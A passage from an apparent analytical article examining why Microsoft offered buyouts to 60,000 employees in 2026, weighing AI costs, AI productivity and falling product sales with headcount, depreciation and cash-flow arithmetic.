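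The investment bank TD Cowen reportedly estimated that Oracle's cuts would free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow. If the estimate is right, a company building data centers can raise substantial cash by cutting payroll, at least when it lays off tens of thousands of people at once. But any layoff of that size frees a lot of cash, whatever the reason for it, so the estimate doesn't show why Oracle made the cuts.

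The wider industry pattern has the same limitation. Google offered buyouts to some employees in June, and Amazon laid off about 30,000 people between late 2025 and early 2026. Herrera described such cuts as a response to rising expenses. When several heavy spenders all reduce staff within a year, a shared cause is likely, and the cost of AI is an obvious candidate, though not the only one. Tech Brew listed Meta next to Block, a payments company that cut about 4,000 jobs in February, roughly 40% of its staff. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, explicitly blamed AI. A company can blame AI because it now does some of the work or because it costs so much, and only the second reason relates to data-center budgets.

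### What Microsoft's executives have said

Microsoft's executives talked about speed, simplicity and changing needs when they announced the 2026 programs. In April, Coleman told staff that the company had to keep "simplifying to support everyone" to sustain its pace. In July she wrote that AI was not replacing the roles Microsoft was eliminating. Her October memo described the buyouts as giving teams "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs". None of these statements connects headcount or operating expenses to AI investment, and a spokesperson has denied that AI was driving the October offer.

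Coleman's phrase "changing needs" is vague enough to include a need for money. It could describe a team whose budget has shrunk because the company is buying more chips, or one that wants to replace some of its project managers with engineers at the same total cost. Because the phrase fits both cases, there is good reason not to count the memo as evidence that cost drove the buyouts.

Hood, the chief financial officer, would know better than almost anyone whether Microsoft had used savings on pay to offset its data-center budget. Two days after the offer, she told staff in a quarterly memo, which Business Insider obtained and John relayed, that she expected "very few people" to accept "because of the growth opportunities here at Microsoft". A finance chief counting on the buyouts for savings would normally hope for more takers, but Hood was also writing to 60,000 people who were still deciding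 whether to stay.

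## Other explanations for the buyouts

Microsoft may have made the October offer for reasons that have little to do with the cost of data centers. The company says it wants to have people where it needs them. Some outsiders think Microsoft needs fewer employees because of AI. Two of the eligible teams, Windows and Xbox, sell products whose revenue is falling.

More than one of these explanations can be true, because each team's leaders decided whether to take part. The heads of Xbox and human resources may have had different reasons for agreeing.

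### Microsoft's own explanation

Microsoft's fullest explanation came from a spokesperson, who told Fortune that the company did not intend to reduce its workforce significantly but wanted "the right talent in the right places" and staff who would help it move quickly. The spokesperson said that similar programs at other companies attract around 3% to 5% of eligible employees, and that Microsoft expected under 5%. With 60,000 eligible employees, 3% to 5% would be 1,800 to 3,000 departures.

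Nadella has emphasized choice more. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 18 November, he said Microsoft had designed the offer so that "everyone felt like they had agency in making choices", according to Arshad (2026), in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*. Coleman's memo mentioned "greater flexibility", which Malinga (2026), in *Microsoft gives eligible employees an exit option*, took to mean that managers could adjust their teams without relying only on compulsory layoffs.

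Joseph Phillips, the Seattle University economist, told Fortune that he did not see the offer as a plan for major downsizing. He based this on Microsoft's headcount over several years.

| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about 144,000 |
| June 2020 | 163,000 |
| June 2022 | 221,000 |
| 2024 | about 228,000 |
| June 2025 | 228,000 |
| June 2026 | 223,000 |

Phillips supplied the 2019 and 2024 figures, and Fortune (2023) reported those for 2020 and 2022. "They have been hiring while they have been laying people off," Phillips said. Microsoft laid off about 15,000 people in 2025 but ended up only 5,000 below its 2024 headcount, so it must have hired enough people to replace everyone who resigned or retired, plus about 10,000 more.

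Microsoft also moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles in the year to July 2026, as Millward reported. It expects fewer people than that to leave under the October offer.

All this fits a company that is rearranging its staff, but it would also fit one that is replacing highly paid employees with lower-paid ones, because a headcount doesn't show what anyone earns.

The table also suggests that Microsoft may have offered the buyouts because it hired too many people during the pandemic. About 77,000 of the 84,000 people it added between 2019 and 2024 had arrived by June 2022. When Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs in January 2023, Joshua White, a finance professor at Vanderbilt University, told Fortune that much of the reason was "overexuberance in hiring".

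Pandemic overhiring was a good explanation in 2023, but it is a weaker one now. In *Microsoft is making room for machines*, an article in the newsletter Exponential View, Azhar (2026) points out that Microsoft has laid off 25,000 people since 2023 and that its headcount has not grown for four years. Microsoft also made the October offer to people who joined long before the pandemic. According to Devadasan, Phillips did note that the workforce was still relatively high, but a surplus from 2022 would be a strange reason to offer buyouts in late 2026.

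#### Why offer it to 60,000 people?

The main problem with Microsoft's explanation is the size of the offer. A company that wants only a few people to leave does not obviously need to offer buyouts to a quarter of its staff.

A company can have an innocent reason for offering buyouts to far more people than it wants to leave. If only 3% to 5% accept, an offer to 10,000 employees produces 300 to 500 departures, so a company that wants two or three thousand volunteers, spread over many teams, has to ask tens of thousands. A wide offer also avoids singling anyone out, since employees who receive the same email as everyone else on their team have no reason to read it as a judgment of their work.

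But this answer means Microsoft does want a certain number of people to leave, even if the number is small. The company has not said publicly what, if anything, should replace them.

A less benign explanation is that the buyouts are a first step toward layoffs. Windows Central's *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees* noted that large companies commonly offer voluntary exits before cutting jobs, and that Microsoft had announced its spring program in April and layoffs in July. *Microsoft offers voluntary exit to 60,000 employees, no age or tenure bar* (Mithun, 2026) observed that the company had not ruled out more layoffs.

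Gergely Orosz, a former Microsoft engineer who hosts the podcast *The Pragmatic Engineer*, asked Nadella about this directly. Nadella did not answer, according to *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* (Constantin, 2026). He did say, "I wish I could just sit here and say it'll all be the same", and added that he could not. If Microsoft announces layoffs early in 2027, its forecast of few departures will have been accurate for the buyout offer but will not have covered all its plans.

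A voluntary offer is also an odd way to get the right talent in the right places. Microsoft chose which teams would get the offer, but each employee on those teams decides whether to leave, and those who can easily find another job have the most to gain from being paid to go. Microsoft evidently saw this problem, since it told Bloomberg that it would sometimes try to keep top talent. Transfers between teams, like the 4,000 it had already made, would also put people where they are needed, with less risk of losing the best of them.

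#### Whether so few will accept

The spring buyout paid better than the October one and went to people late in their careers, many of whom could afford to retire. More than 30% of eligible employees took it, but because of these differences, that rate isn't a fair basis for judging whether the forecast of under 5% for October is too low.

The October package also only matches Microsoft's standard severance, so fear of layoffs alone is a weak reason to accept it. An employee who expects to be laid off next summer would leave on 31 December with severance if they accepted. If they waited, they would earn another six months of salary and then get roughly the same severance, assuming Microsoft doesn't make its terms worse.

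Also, many of the employees most likely to take a buyout already took one in the spring. About 5,750 of the people Microsoft invited at the time turned down the better terms, so few of them will want the worse ones six months later.

Microsoft's forecast is therefore believable, although outsiders can't easily check its range of 3% to 5% for other companies, because many employers never publish their acceptance rates. The modest terms also support Microsoft's explanation, since a company that badly wanted people to leave could have paid them more, as Microsoft did in the spring.

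### Whether Microsoft needs fewer people because of AI

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Nadella. At the DealBook Summit, he presented the team behind Cowork, an AI agent in Microsoft's office software, as a model for other teams. "They build a software factory that builds the product," Nadella said. The team has 11 developers, Arshad reported, and they direct AI agents that do most of the work.

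Nadella told Orosz that Microsoft's 200,000 people would "have to be configured in different ways". EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Nadella Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer* (2026) reported from the same interview that he expected both the size of teams and the way they work to change. If 11 people can build a product that used to need 50, Microsoft probably has little reason to keep every team at its present size.

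Merill Fernando, a former product manager at Microsoft, argued on X that the company should have a smaller workforce and use AI agents more widely. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Announces Voluntary Exit Offer as Former Manager Urges Leaner AI Teams* (2026), Fernando complained that teams had been slow to adopt managed identities, a feature that lets one program sign in to another without a stored password, because each team had its own priorities and decision-makers. This is a good argument for having fewer decision-makers, but it would have applied equally before AI agents existed.

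The financier Steven Rattner (2026) calculated that Microsoft's revenue had grown 67% since 2022, to $332 billion, while its workforce had grown 1%. He concluded that big technology companies were among the first where AI was affecting jobs.

#### Paying for a server and being replaced by one

It is easy to confuse this explanation with the cost-pressure argument, because both involve fewer people and more machines. Fortune's phrase for what some economists see in the offer, a shift toward "fewer workers and more equipment", covers either. (The same article's summary has outside economists largely agreeing with Microsoft that the offer is not about cutting headcount. The two views are compatible if the economists think the shift will take years.)

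Alder Maps, the invented map company, shows the difference. It employs three mapmakers, who each draw 100 maps a year. It buys a $120,000 server, and one mapmaker leaves.

Suppose Alder bought the server to rent to customers and cut the job to pay for it. The server draws no maps, so the two remaining mapmakers produce 200 a year. If the server instead runs software that does a third of the drawing, the two mapmakers still produce 300.

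| | Alder cuts the job to pay for the server | The server does the mapmaker's work |
|---|---|---|
| Maps drawn each year before | 300 | 300 |
| Maps drawn each year after | 200 | 300 |
| If the server had been free | The mapmaker keeps the job | The mapmaker still loses the job |

The last row is the useful test for Microsoft. If the company would still want fewer employees with free data centers, it is responding to AI's capabilities rather than its cost.

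Microsoft's $170 billion data-center budget is not evidence that AI is doing the work of its staff. The company rents out much of its computing power. When a bank runs its own AI agents on a Microsoft server, Microsoft earns revenue, but the server does no work for Microsoft's finance department. The agents that help 11 developers build Cowork presumably need only a tiny share of the company's chips. Microsoft could therefore need fewer developers even if it halved the budget, and doubling it would not necessarily reduce the number it needs.

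#### What revenue per employee can show

Rattner's figures are right, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Microsoft's rapid headcount growth ended in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that year. Anthropic released Claude Code, the programming tool that made coding agents popular, in 2025. AI can't have done much of Microsoft's work in the first half of the period.

Microsoft also gets a growing share of its revenue from its Azure cloud business, and renting out computers takes few people. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites an estimate that a typical large data center for AI training costs about $8.2 billion, and typical estimates that it employs only 50 to 150 people once it is running. A company's revenue per employee will rise as it adds data centers, even if AI doesn't take over anyone's job.

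Krugman, an economist, was writing about the whole US economy. He worries that data centers attract money that other industries would have used to employ far more people. By his calculation, $8 billion supports more than 10,000 jobs in other industries but about 100 in a data center. If he is right, AI spending could reduce employment even if AI doesn't do any of the work people do now.

The most recent year is better evidence than the four years together, because coding agents were in common use by then. Azhar calculates that in the year to June 2026, Microsoft's revenue growth exceeded its headcount growth by 20 percentage points, the widest gap on record. But demand for Azure was also growing very fast, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to agents.

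Azhar concludes that AI is "not yet" doing the work. He thinks Microsoft is betting that it can become much more productive still, and that offering paid exits to a quarter of its staff takes "extraordinary confidence" in how lean the business can be. That seems too strong, because Microsoft expects fewer than 3,000 people to accept, and a company doesn't need extraordinary confidence to manage without about 1.3% of its workforce.

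#### What Nadella did and didn't say

The main difficulty with the AI explanation is that Microsoft's leaders have not endorsed it. Coleman denied in July that AI was replacing the eliminated roles and said the cuts were a way to concentrate people and money on the company's priorities. *Microsoft Restructures Workforce, Eliminates About 4,800 Positions* (Ramel, 2026) summarizes the reasons as shifting business priorities, changing customer demands and new ways of operating. Millward reported that another factor was Microsoft's creation of Frontier Co., a unit whose engineers work alongside customers.

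Even when Nadella talked about configuring people differently, he said he hoped all 200,000 would flourish, adding "and growing even". At the DealBook Summit, he said software engineering was "very much alive" and would thrive in a different form.

A chief executive has reason to be reassuring, because announcing that agents were about to replace thousands of engineers would alarm the people Microsoft wants to keep.

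Nadella told Orosz that he couldn't say every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" about transforming, and that anyone who felt stuck in their team could "vote with your feet". Arshad understood him to mean that people who don't want to adapt to AI can take the exit package. But the quoted words describe an employee who feels stuck in a team that hasn't changed, so Nadella may have been talking to people who want to work with AI and whose managers are too slow. Constantin's account supports this second reading, since Nadella added that many of the places such people could go were inside Microsoft.

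If Arshad is right, Microsoft is using the offer to shed people who resist AI. Under the other explanation, Microsoft could lose some of the people most eager to use AI.

AI could also have prompted the offer by changing what Microsoft has to build, without doing any employee's work. Nadella admitted to Orosz that Claude Code had caught the company off guard by moving programming away from the kind of editor Microsoft was known for. "AI-first product building in that sense is unforgiving," he said, and he advised against falling in love with what one has built. A company that has to change its products that quickly may want different engineers but the same number of them. This explanation is close to Microsoft's own, but adds that a competitor made the change urgent.

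A company that needs fewer people can hire less, which is much cheaper than paying employees to leave. If AI is reducing Microsoft's need for staff, the effect should therefore appear first in hiring. Constantin reports that Nadella also discussed a slowdown in junior hiring.

### Falling sales at Windows and Xbox

Companies often cut staff in shrinking businesses, which is the simplest explanation for some of the buyouts and doesn't involve AI. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its results for July to September 2026, shows two such businesses.

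| Part of Microsoft | Change in revenue from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Windows OEM and Devices | −22% |
| Xbox content and services | −2% |
| Search and advertising (excluding payments to partners for traffic) | +12% |
| All of Devices and Consumer | −3% |
| Azure | +48% |
| All of Agents and Infra | +25% |

Windows OEM and Devices revenue is mostly what computer makers pay to install Windows on new PCs, plus sales of Microsoft's own hardware. It is part of the Devices and Consumer division, which had revenue of $15.5 billion, compared with $76.8 billion for Agents and Infra, the division that includes Azure. Microsoft published these numbers two days after the offer, but the heads of Windows and Xbox would already have known roughly how the quarter had gone.

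Both businesses were on the leaked lists of eligible teams. Xbox had also lost jobs in the layoffs of July 2025 and July 2026. Xbox staff would hardly need data-center spending to explain the October offer, which continued more than a year of cuts.

The drop at Windows is large but may be partly temporary. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so many people and companies probably bought new PCs in the months before. That makes July to September 2025 a hard quarter to match. The 2% fall at Xbox would not justify many buyouts on its own.

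Data-center spending could have contributed to the weakness of Windows. The industry's building boom has pushed up the price of memory chips, which go into PCs as well as servers. If computer makers raised their prices and sold fewer machines, Microsoft would collect less for Windows. The spending would then have led to buyouts in the Windows team by reducing PC sales, without anyone at Microsoft deciding to cut payroll to fund a data center. The results don't show how much of the 22% came from memory prices, so this is only a possibility.

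The main difficulty is that falling sales can explain only part of the list. Finance and human resources don't sell anything, and the AI teams don't appear to be in a shrinking business.

Copilot may be a partial exception. In April 2026, Allwork.Space carried a Reuters report that 365 Copilot, the version for Microsoft's office software, had reached only slightly more than 3% of the company's 450 million Microsoft 365 customers, or about 14 million users. That is a lot for a new product but disappointing for one Microsoft had promoted so heavily. A manager could reasonably respond to slow adoption by reorganizing the team. However, the figure was six months old when Microsoft made the offer, and slow adoption is different from falling revenue.

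### What the choice of teams shows

The leaked lists provide a rough test of these explanations, because each implies that Microsoft would include different teams. If Microsoft is moving people toward its priorities, it should leave the teams it considers most important out of the offer. If AI is doing more of the work, the offer should go to teams that mainly write code or handle documents. If Microsoft is shrinking weak products, the offer should go to the teams working on those products and few others.

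| Team | Reported status | Moving people toward priorities | AI doing more of the work | Shrinking weak products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows + Devices, Xbox | Eligible | Plausible | Plausible | Expected |
| Copilot, AI experiences | Eligible | Surprising | Expected | Surprising, unless Copilot counts as weak |
| Finance, human resources | Eligible | Plausible | Expected | Surprising |
| Security | Excluded | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
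| Some data-center staff | Excluded | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Sales | Excluded | Expected | Unclear | Expected |

The data-center row doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because under any of them Microsoft would be unlikely to pay data-center workers to leave. The company is adding about two dozen data centers a quarter and needs people to run them. Much of their work is physical, and demand for the data centers is growing quickly.

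The exclusion of sales doesn't prove much either. Microsoft had already left people with sales incentive plans out of the spring program, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Retirement Buyouts to Thousands of Employees* reported. It may have wanted to avoid losing salespeople in the middle of negotiations with customers. It had also cut jobs in its commercial organization in July, so it may have seen no need to cut jobs there again so soon.

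The exclusion of security staff is more informative. Security engineers write code and sort through large numbers of alerts, and AI agents can help with both, so a company that was reducing staff wherever AI could do the work would have little reason to leave them out. But in *Recommitting to our why, what, and how* (2025), a memo to Microsoft staff, Nadella named security as one of three business priorities and called security and quality "non-negotiable". The exclusion fits Microsoft's explanation well, but it doesn't refute the AI explanation, because a company might keep its security staff as a precaution even if it thought agents could do much of their work.

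Nadella's other two priorities in the same memo were quality and "AI transformation", and Copilot is central to AI transformation. If being a priority protected the security team, it should have protected Copilot too.

Microsoft could reply that an important team may need different people rather than more of them, and Nadella's praise for an 11-person team suggests he would say that. The reply is fair, but it makes the explanation very hard to disprove, because Microsoft can call a team a priority whether it was excluded from the buyouts or included because it needs to change. Coleman wrote in the October memo that whether a team took part depended on its business's priorities, its promises to customers and the staff it needed, which would be true of almost any list of teams.

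Finance and human resources fit the AI explanation best, since both involve a lot of routine work with documents. They also fit cost-cutting, because a manager looking for savings would start with overhead whether or not AI could do any of the work. The excluded teams mostly sell things, protect customers or keep the data centers running. A company trying to save money without losing revenue would have excluded similar teams, so the choice doesn't count against the cost-pressure argument.

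The lists are limited evidence because they come from unnamed sources and don't show how many of the 60,000 are on each team. Falling sales would explain most of the offer if 40,000 of them work on Windows and Xbox, but very little if 5,000 do. The labels are also broad, so "finance" could mean accountants who process invoices or analysts who plan the data-center budget.

Falling sales probably explain much of why Xbox and Windows took part, but they don't explain the other groups' participation well. AI's effect on the work is a plausible reason in finance, human resources and the software teams, though nobody has shown that AI was already doing the work of the people Microsoft invited to leave. Microsoft's explanation is consistent with the whole list, mainly because it is so broad.

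Hiring in 2027 will be a better test than the lists. If Microsoft's explanation is complete, it should recruit people with different skills for many of the same teams, and its headcount in June 2027 should be close to 223,000. If AI is reducing the need for staff, Microsoft should leave most of the jobs in finance and software, as well as in Windows, unfilled while those teams produce as much as before. If weak products are the reason, only Windows and Xbox should shrink. A smaller Xbox team would fit all three explanations, so the numbers for Copilot and finance would be most useful, but Microsoft doesn't publish them.

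## How much the buyouts could save against the data-center bill

If 3,000 people accept the October offer, Microsoft will save roughly $0.9 billion a year on pay. It would spend that much about every two days under the 2026 capital expenditure forecast of $170 billion.

The buyouts therefore can't pay for the data centers. But comparing the savings with the data-center bill understates them, because Microsoft saves a departed employee's pay every year and a server bought in 2026 will still be running in 2030. Depreciation is a fairer comparison because it spreads a server's cost over the years it is used. The savings are about 4% of depreciation, compared with about 0.5% of the bill.

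### What an employee costs

The best public starting point is the pay of Microsoft's median employee. *Microsoft CEO Makes 480 Times As Much As The Median Company Worker* puts it at $200,972 in fiscal 2025, citing the company's yearly filing on executive pay. Under US rules, that figure includes bonuses and stock, but it leaves out payroll taxes and most of the cost of health insurance and other benefits. Assuming those add 20%, the median employee costs Microsoft about $240,000 a year.

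The average is probably higher, because a minority of employees earn far more than the median. As a rough check, Microsoft's operating expenses were $70.2 billion in fiscal 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), or about $315,000 for each of its 223,000 employees. That total includes costs other than pay, such as $2.7 billion of advertising and the computing power that researchers use to train AI, but it leaves out employees whose pay counts as cost of revenue, such as support staff and consultants.

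The calculations below use $300,000 per employee. That is probably a little high, which favors the view that the buyouts help pay for data centers.

Pay in India, one of the four countries in the offer, is much lower. The worldwide median already reflects Indian salaries, but the people who accept may not be typical of the whole company. If a fifth of them work in India and cost $80,000 each, while the rest cost $300,000, the average falls to $256,000. In that case, 3,000 departures save about $0.77 billion instead of $0.9 billion.

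Microsoft also pays part of the $300,000 in stock. Its stock compensation was $12.4 billion in fiscal 2026, or about $56,000 per employee, so a typical departure would save closer to $244,000 in cash.

### Savings at three levels of uptake

The table assumes that Microsoft replaces nobody who leaves, and it excludes severance for now. The 5% uptake is the top of Microsoft's forecast, and 30% is roughly the rate in the spring program. The row in which all 60,000 leave shows the most the offer could save, though nobody expects that many to go.

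| Uptake | Departures | Saved each year at $200,000 each | At $300,000 | At $400,000 | $300,000 case as a share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,000 | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.5% |
| 30% | 18,000 | $3.6 billion | $5.4 billion | $7.2 billion | 3% |
| 100% | 60,000 | $12 billion | $18 billion | $24 billion | 11% |

Uptake affects the savings much more than the assumed cost per employee does. Doubling that cost from $200,000 to $400,000 doubles the savings, adding $0.6 billion at 5% uptake, while raising uptake from 5% to 30% multiplies the savings by six.

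Even if Microsoft dismissed all 223,000 of its employees, it would save about $67 billion a year, less than 40% of the capital spending forecast. It would need to cut 567,000 employees to cover the whole amount.

The table also assumes that everyone who accepts would otherwise have stayed, which is surely wrong because Coleman aimed the offer at people already thinking of leaving. Tsai (2026), in *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue*, quotes an anonymous former employee who resigned in June after doing very little work for six months. This person expected that staying would have led to a layoff or, with luck, lasting until the buyout. If the offer had come in the spring, Microsoft might have paid severance to someone who ended up resigning without it.

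Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 employees would have resigned during 2027 anyway, at midyear on average, and Microsoft would not have replaced them. The buyouts would then save $0.75 billion in 2027 and $0.6 billion a year after that.

### A year's pay and a six-year server

Alder Maps, a fictional map company, buys a $120,000 server, which adds $30,000 of depreciation a year for four years. A part-time bookkeeper who costs $30,000 a year leaves, and Alder doesn't hire a replacement.

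Alder saves a quarter of the server's price in each of the four years. That equals the server's annual depreciation, so Alder's profit doesn't change.

The saving from the buyouts can be compared with this year's data-center spending to see how much of the cash bill it covers, or with depreciation to see how well it protects profit.

About three quarters of Microsoft's recent capex went to short-lived assets, mainly chips. Applying that share to the full $170 billion gives $127.5 billion of short-lived assets and $42.5 billion of long-lived ones. (The short-lived share was nearer two thirds early in 2026, which would lower the results slightly.)

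If the first group lasts six years and the second lasts fifteen, the yearly charge is:

- $127.5 billion ÷ 6 = $21.3 billion
- $42.5 billion ÷ 15 = $2.8 billion

The total is about $24 billion a year. That equals the pay of about 80,000 people at $300,000 each, which is more people than Microsoft invited to leave.

#### The longer life of data centers

In 2022, Microsoft raised the depreciation life of its servers from four years to six. Since July, it has depreciated buildings over 25 years, so the 15-year figure is out of date. Hood said on Microsoft's July call that the 25-year life reflected how long the company had used such buildings and expected to use them in future.

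Suppose Alder buys a small data center for $1,500,000. If it spreads the cost over 15 years, depreciation is $100,000 a year. If it spreads the cost over 25 years, depreciation is $60,000 a year, so its profit is $40,000 higher in each of the first 15 years. In each of the last ten years, its profit is $60,000 lower, because the 15-year schedule would have had no charges left. The increase and the decrease each total $600,000, so they cancel out. Alder pays the builder the same price on the same day in both cases.

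Depreciating Microsoft's long-lived assets over 25 years reduces their yearly charge from $2.8 billion to $1.7 billion. This change in an accounting estimate raises reported profit by $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than 3,000 departures would.

The real gain from extending data-center lifespans is smaller because companies don't depreciate land, don't start depreciating a building until it is ready for use, and usually spread the cost of a leased building over the lease if that is shorter than the building's life. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) is right that the change reduces costs, but Hood expected only a "minimal benefit" to operating income in fiscal 2027.

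The life of the chips matters far more, as the last row of this table shows.

| Life of chips and servers | Life of other assets | Depreciation per year | Equal to the pay of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 15 years | $24.1 billion | 80,000 people |
| 6 years | 25 years | $23.0 billion | 77,000 people |
| 4 years | 25 years | $33.6 billion | 112,000 people |

Nobody knows yet how long the current AI chips will stay worth running. If Microsoft had to go back to spreading the cost of these purchases over four years, its yearly charge for them would rise by more than $10 billion, over half of what it would save if all 60,000 people left.

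Based on the published useful lives of the assets, the savings would equal about 4% of the yearly depreciation on 2026's purchases at 5% uptake, 24% at 30% uptake and 78% at 100% uptake. The buyouts could therefore offset a noticeable part of the new depreciation if uptake matched the spring program, but very little at the uptake Microsoft forecasts.

The company's past accounts support the same conclusion without any assumptions about asset lives. Depreciation, amortization and similar charges rose by $9.1 billion, from $29.4 billion in fiscal 2025 to $38.5 billion in fiscal 2026. That increase is ten times what 3,000 departures would save, although some of these charges are unrelated to data centers.

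Depreciation charges will keep rising. The book value of Microsoft's property and equipment grew 53% in the same year, from $205 billion to $313 billion, while the charges grew 31%. Part of the gap probably comes from equipment that arrived late in the year and buildings still under construction.

### What severance takes back

Microsoft has to pay people to leave before it saves anything. In April, it forecast that the spring program would cost about $900 million, including $550 million in operating expenses and $350 million in cost of revenue. The program cost less than forecast, but Hood didn't give a dollar figure in her prepared remarks in July.

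The forecast implies that Microsoft paid less than $300,000 per person if 3,000 people retired. Tsai quotes a social-media post by Dare Obasanjo that puts the number at about 2,625, or exactly 30% of those eligible, which would raise the maximum to about $343,000 per person. If each departure saved $300,000 a year, Microsoft would recover the money in at most 12 to 14 months. It probably took less time, because long-serving employees tend to earn more than average.

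The October offer should cost less per person, because its terms are less generous and recent recruits can take it. Hood said on the October call that Microsoft had included an estimate for the offer in its cost forecast for October to December (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*). She didn't give the amount separately, though she had in April.

The next table shows three possible costs for 3,000 departures. The middle one, half the spring ceiling, is a guess, though it seems the most reasonable of the three.

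| Severance per person | Total | Time to earn it back | Effect on fiscal 2027 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $150 million | 2 months | $300 million higher |
| $150,000 | $450 million | 6 months | None |
| $300,000 | $900 million | 12 months | $450 million lower |

Employees who take the buyout leave on 31 December and fiscal 2027 ends in June, so Microsoft gets only six months of savings that year, or $450 million. In the middle case, severance offsets all of it, so a manager using the buyouts to raise profit would have to be thinking about fiscal 2028 or later.

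The buyouts still pay for themselves quickly compared with most investments. Microsoft keeps the full saving from the second year on if it doesn't refill the jobs.

### Whether small savings still matter

In *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake*, Bramwell (2026) writes that the offer comes as Microsoft "tries to control its labor costs while avoiding layoffs". Someone who thinks this was the purpose could accept the arithmetic above and still argue that $0.9 billion is worth having, because the savings recur, improve the operating margin, and add to earlier cuts.

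A single round of buyouts would save $0.9 billion every year, but continued purchases would add to depreciation. If Microsoft spends another $170 billion on the same mix of assets in 2027 and again in 2028, the yearly depreciation on those three years of purchases will be about $69 billion. The savings would shrink from 4% of the new depreciation to a little over 1%, and Microsoft would need a new round of buyouts every year to keep them at 4%.

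The argument about margins is stronger. On fiscal 2026 revenue of $331.8 billion, saving $0.9 billion would add about a quarter of a percentage point to operating margin. That is not trivial compared with the drop of less than a point that Hood told investors in July to expect in fiscal 2027. But for the reasons already given, the savings would come too late to help much that year.

Investors might also value a lasting saving at many times its yearly amount. Saving $0.9 billion a year would add about $0.72 billion to annual profit after tax at 20%. Microsoft's shares were trading at about 27 times earnings, so investors who believed the saving was permanent might add $19 billion to the company's value. That is a large sum for 3,000 departures, but only 0.5% of Microsoft's $3.8 trillion value. Any extra depreciation that new revenue didn't cover would lower the company's value by the same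 multiple.

The argument from earlier cuts is the strongest of the three. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 67% Revenue Growth in Four Years* (2026) reported that Microsoft's headcount fell by 5,000 in the year to June 2026. The 4,800 jobs it cut in July and 3,000 departures in December bring the total to 12,800. If Microsoft doesn't refill any of those last 7,800 jobs, it will spend about $3.8 billion a year less on pay than it would with its June 2025 headcount. That saving is about a sixth of the yearly depreciation on 2026's purchases, and less than a quarter of the saving comes from the October offer.

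Holding headcount flat since 2022 has probably saved much more than the buyouts could. Microsoft had 221,000 employees in June 2022. If that number had grown by 5% a year, far more slowly than during the pandemic, it would have reached about 269,000 by June 2026. Those 46,000 extra people would cost nearly $14 billion a year, or 60% of the depreciation on a year's purchases.

In April, Hood forecast that headcount would fall in fiscal 2027 but that operating expenses would grow by a mid to high single-digit percentage, partly because of spending on AI computing power, data and talent. Growth of 7% would add about $4.9 billion, more than five times what the October offer is likely to save.

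A saving of $0.9 billion could matter most in those operating expenses. Microsoft's research and development budget pays for engineers and the computing power they use to train AI models. It grew by $3.1 billion in fiscal 2026, to $35.6 billion. If all 3,000 people came from research and development, their pay would cover almost 30% of another increase of that size. The head of an engineering team with a fixed budget might well give up a few salaries for more computing power, even though those salaries would be a tiny fraction of $170 billion.

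There is no public evidence that team leaders faced such a choice, and the size of the savings isn't evidence either way, because Microsoft would save the same $0.9 billion if its managers had made the offer purely to change the mix of skills on their teams and then hired slowly.

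## Whether Microsoft's cash and profit margins were under pressure

Microsoft could pay for its data centers in the September 2026 quarter without cutting jobs. It had $18.6 billion of free cash flow after buying $39.4 billion of property and equipment. Three days after the October buyout offer, it borrowed another $25 billion without difficulty.

Microsoft's profit margins give more support to the argument that it was under cost pressure. The cost of serving customers is growing faster than revenue, but the operating margin has stayed near 50% because operating expenses are growing much more slowly. Managers who want to keep it there have a reason to watch payroll, even though the company has plenty of cash.

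### Cash left after capital spending

On 28 October, Microsoft reported revenue of $92.3 billion for July to September, up 19% from a year earlier, and operating income of $45.9 billion, up 21%. Net income rose 32%, but much of that increase was due to a loss on OpenAI that had lowered the year-earlier figure. Excluding the OpenAI investments, net income rose 18%.

Profit doesn't reliably show whether a company is short of cash. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, gives the cash figures for the quarter. VectorShift's *2026 q1 summary* gives the figures for a year earlier.

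| | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $45.1 billion | $58.0 billion | +$12.9 billion |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $19.4 billion | $39.4 billion | +$20.0 billion |
| Free cash flow | $25.7 billion | $18.6 billion | −$7.1 billion |

Microsoft's operations brought in far more cash than a year earlier, but its payments for property and equipment doubled, so free cash flow fell by 28%. Those payments took 68% of the cash from operations, up from 43%.

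Microsoft's cash is under pressure. If capital spending rose by another $20 billion a quarter and cash from operations stayed the same, free cash flow would be slightly negative. Hood expects spending to accelerate in early 2027. Repayments on finance leases also use cash, but free cash flow leaves them out.

Hood nevertheless forecast in July that free cash flow would be positive for fiscal 2027 as a whole, and she repeated the forecast in October. Any positive total for the year would meet that forecast, even if free cash flow were negative in a single quarter.

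Microsoft also paid shareholders $10.2 billion in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks, which left $8.4 billion. In fiscal 2026 it paid them more than $43 billion. The departure of 3,000 employees would likely save $0.9 billion a year, about as much as shareholders received every eight days in the September quarter.

A company that was desperate for cash would normally stop buying its own shares before it paid employees to leave.

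### The $25 billion bond sale

On the October call, Hood told investors that Microsoft would seek more funding "when we believe it is attractive to do so". She cited the need to preserve cash flow and financial flexibility, according to the Reuters story *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Saeed Azhar, 2026). The company sold the bonds the next day, in its first US bond sale in more than nine years.

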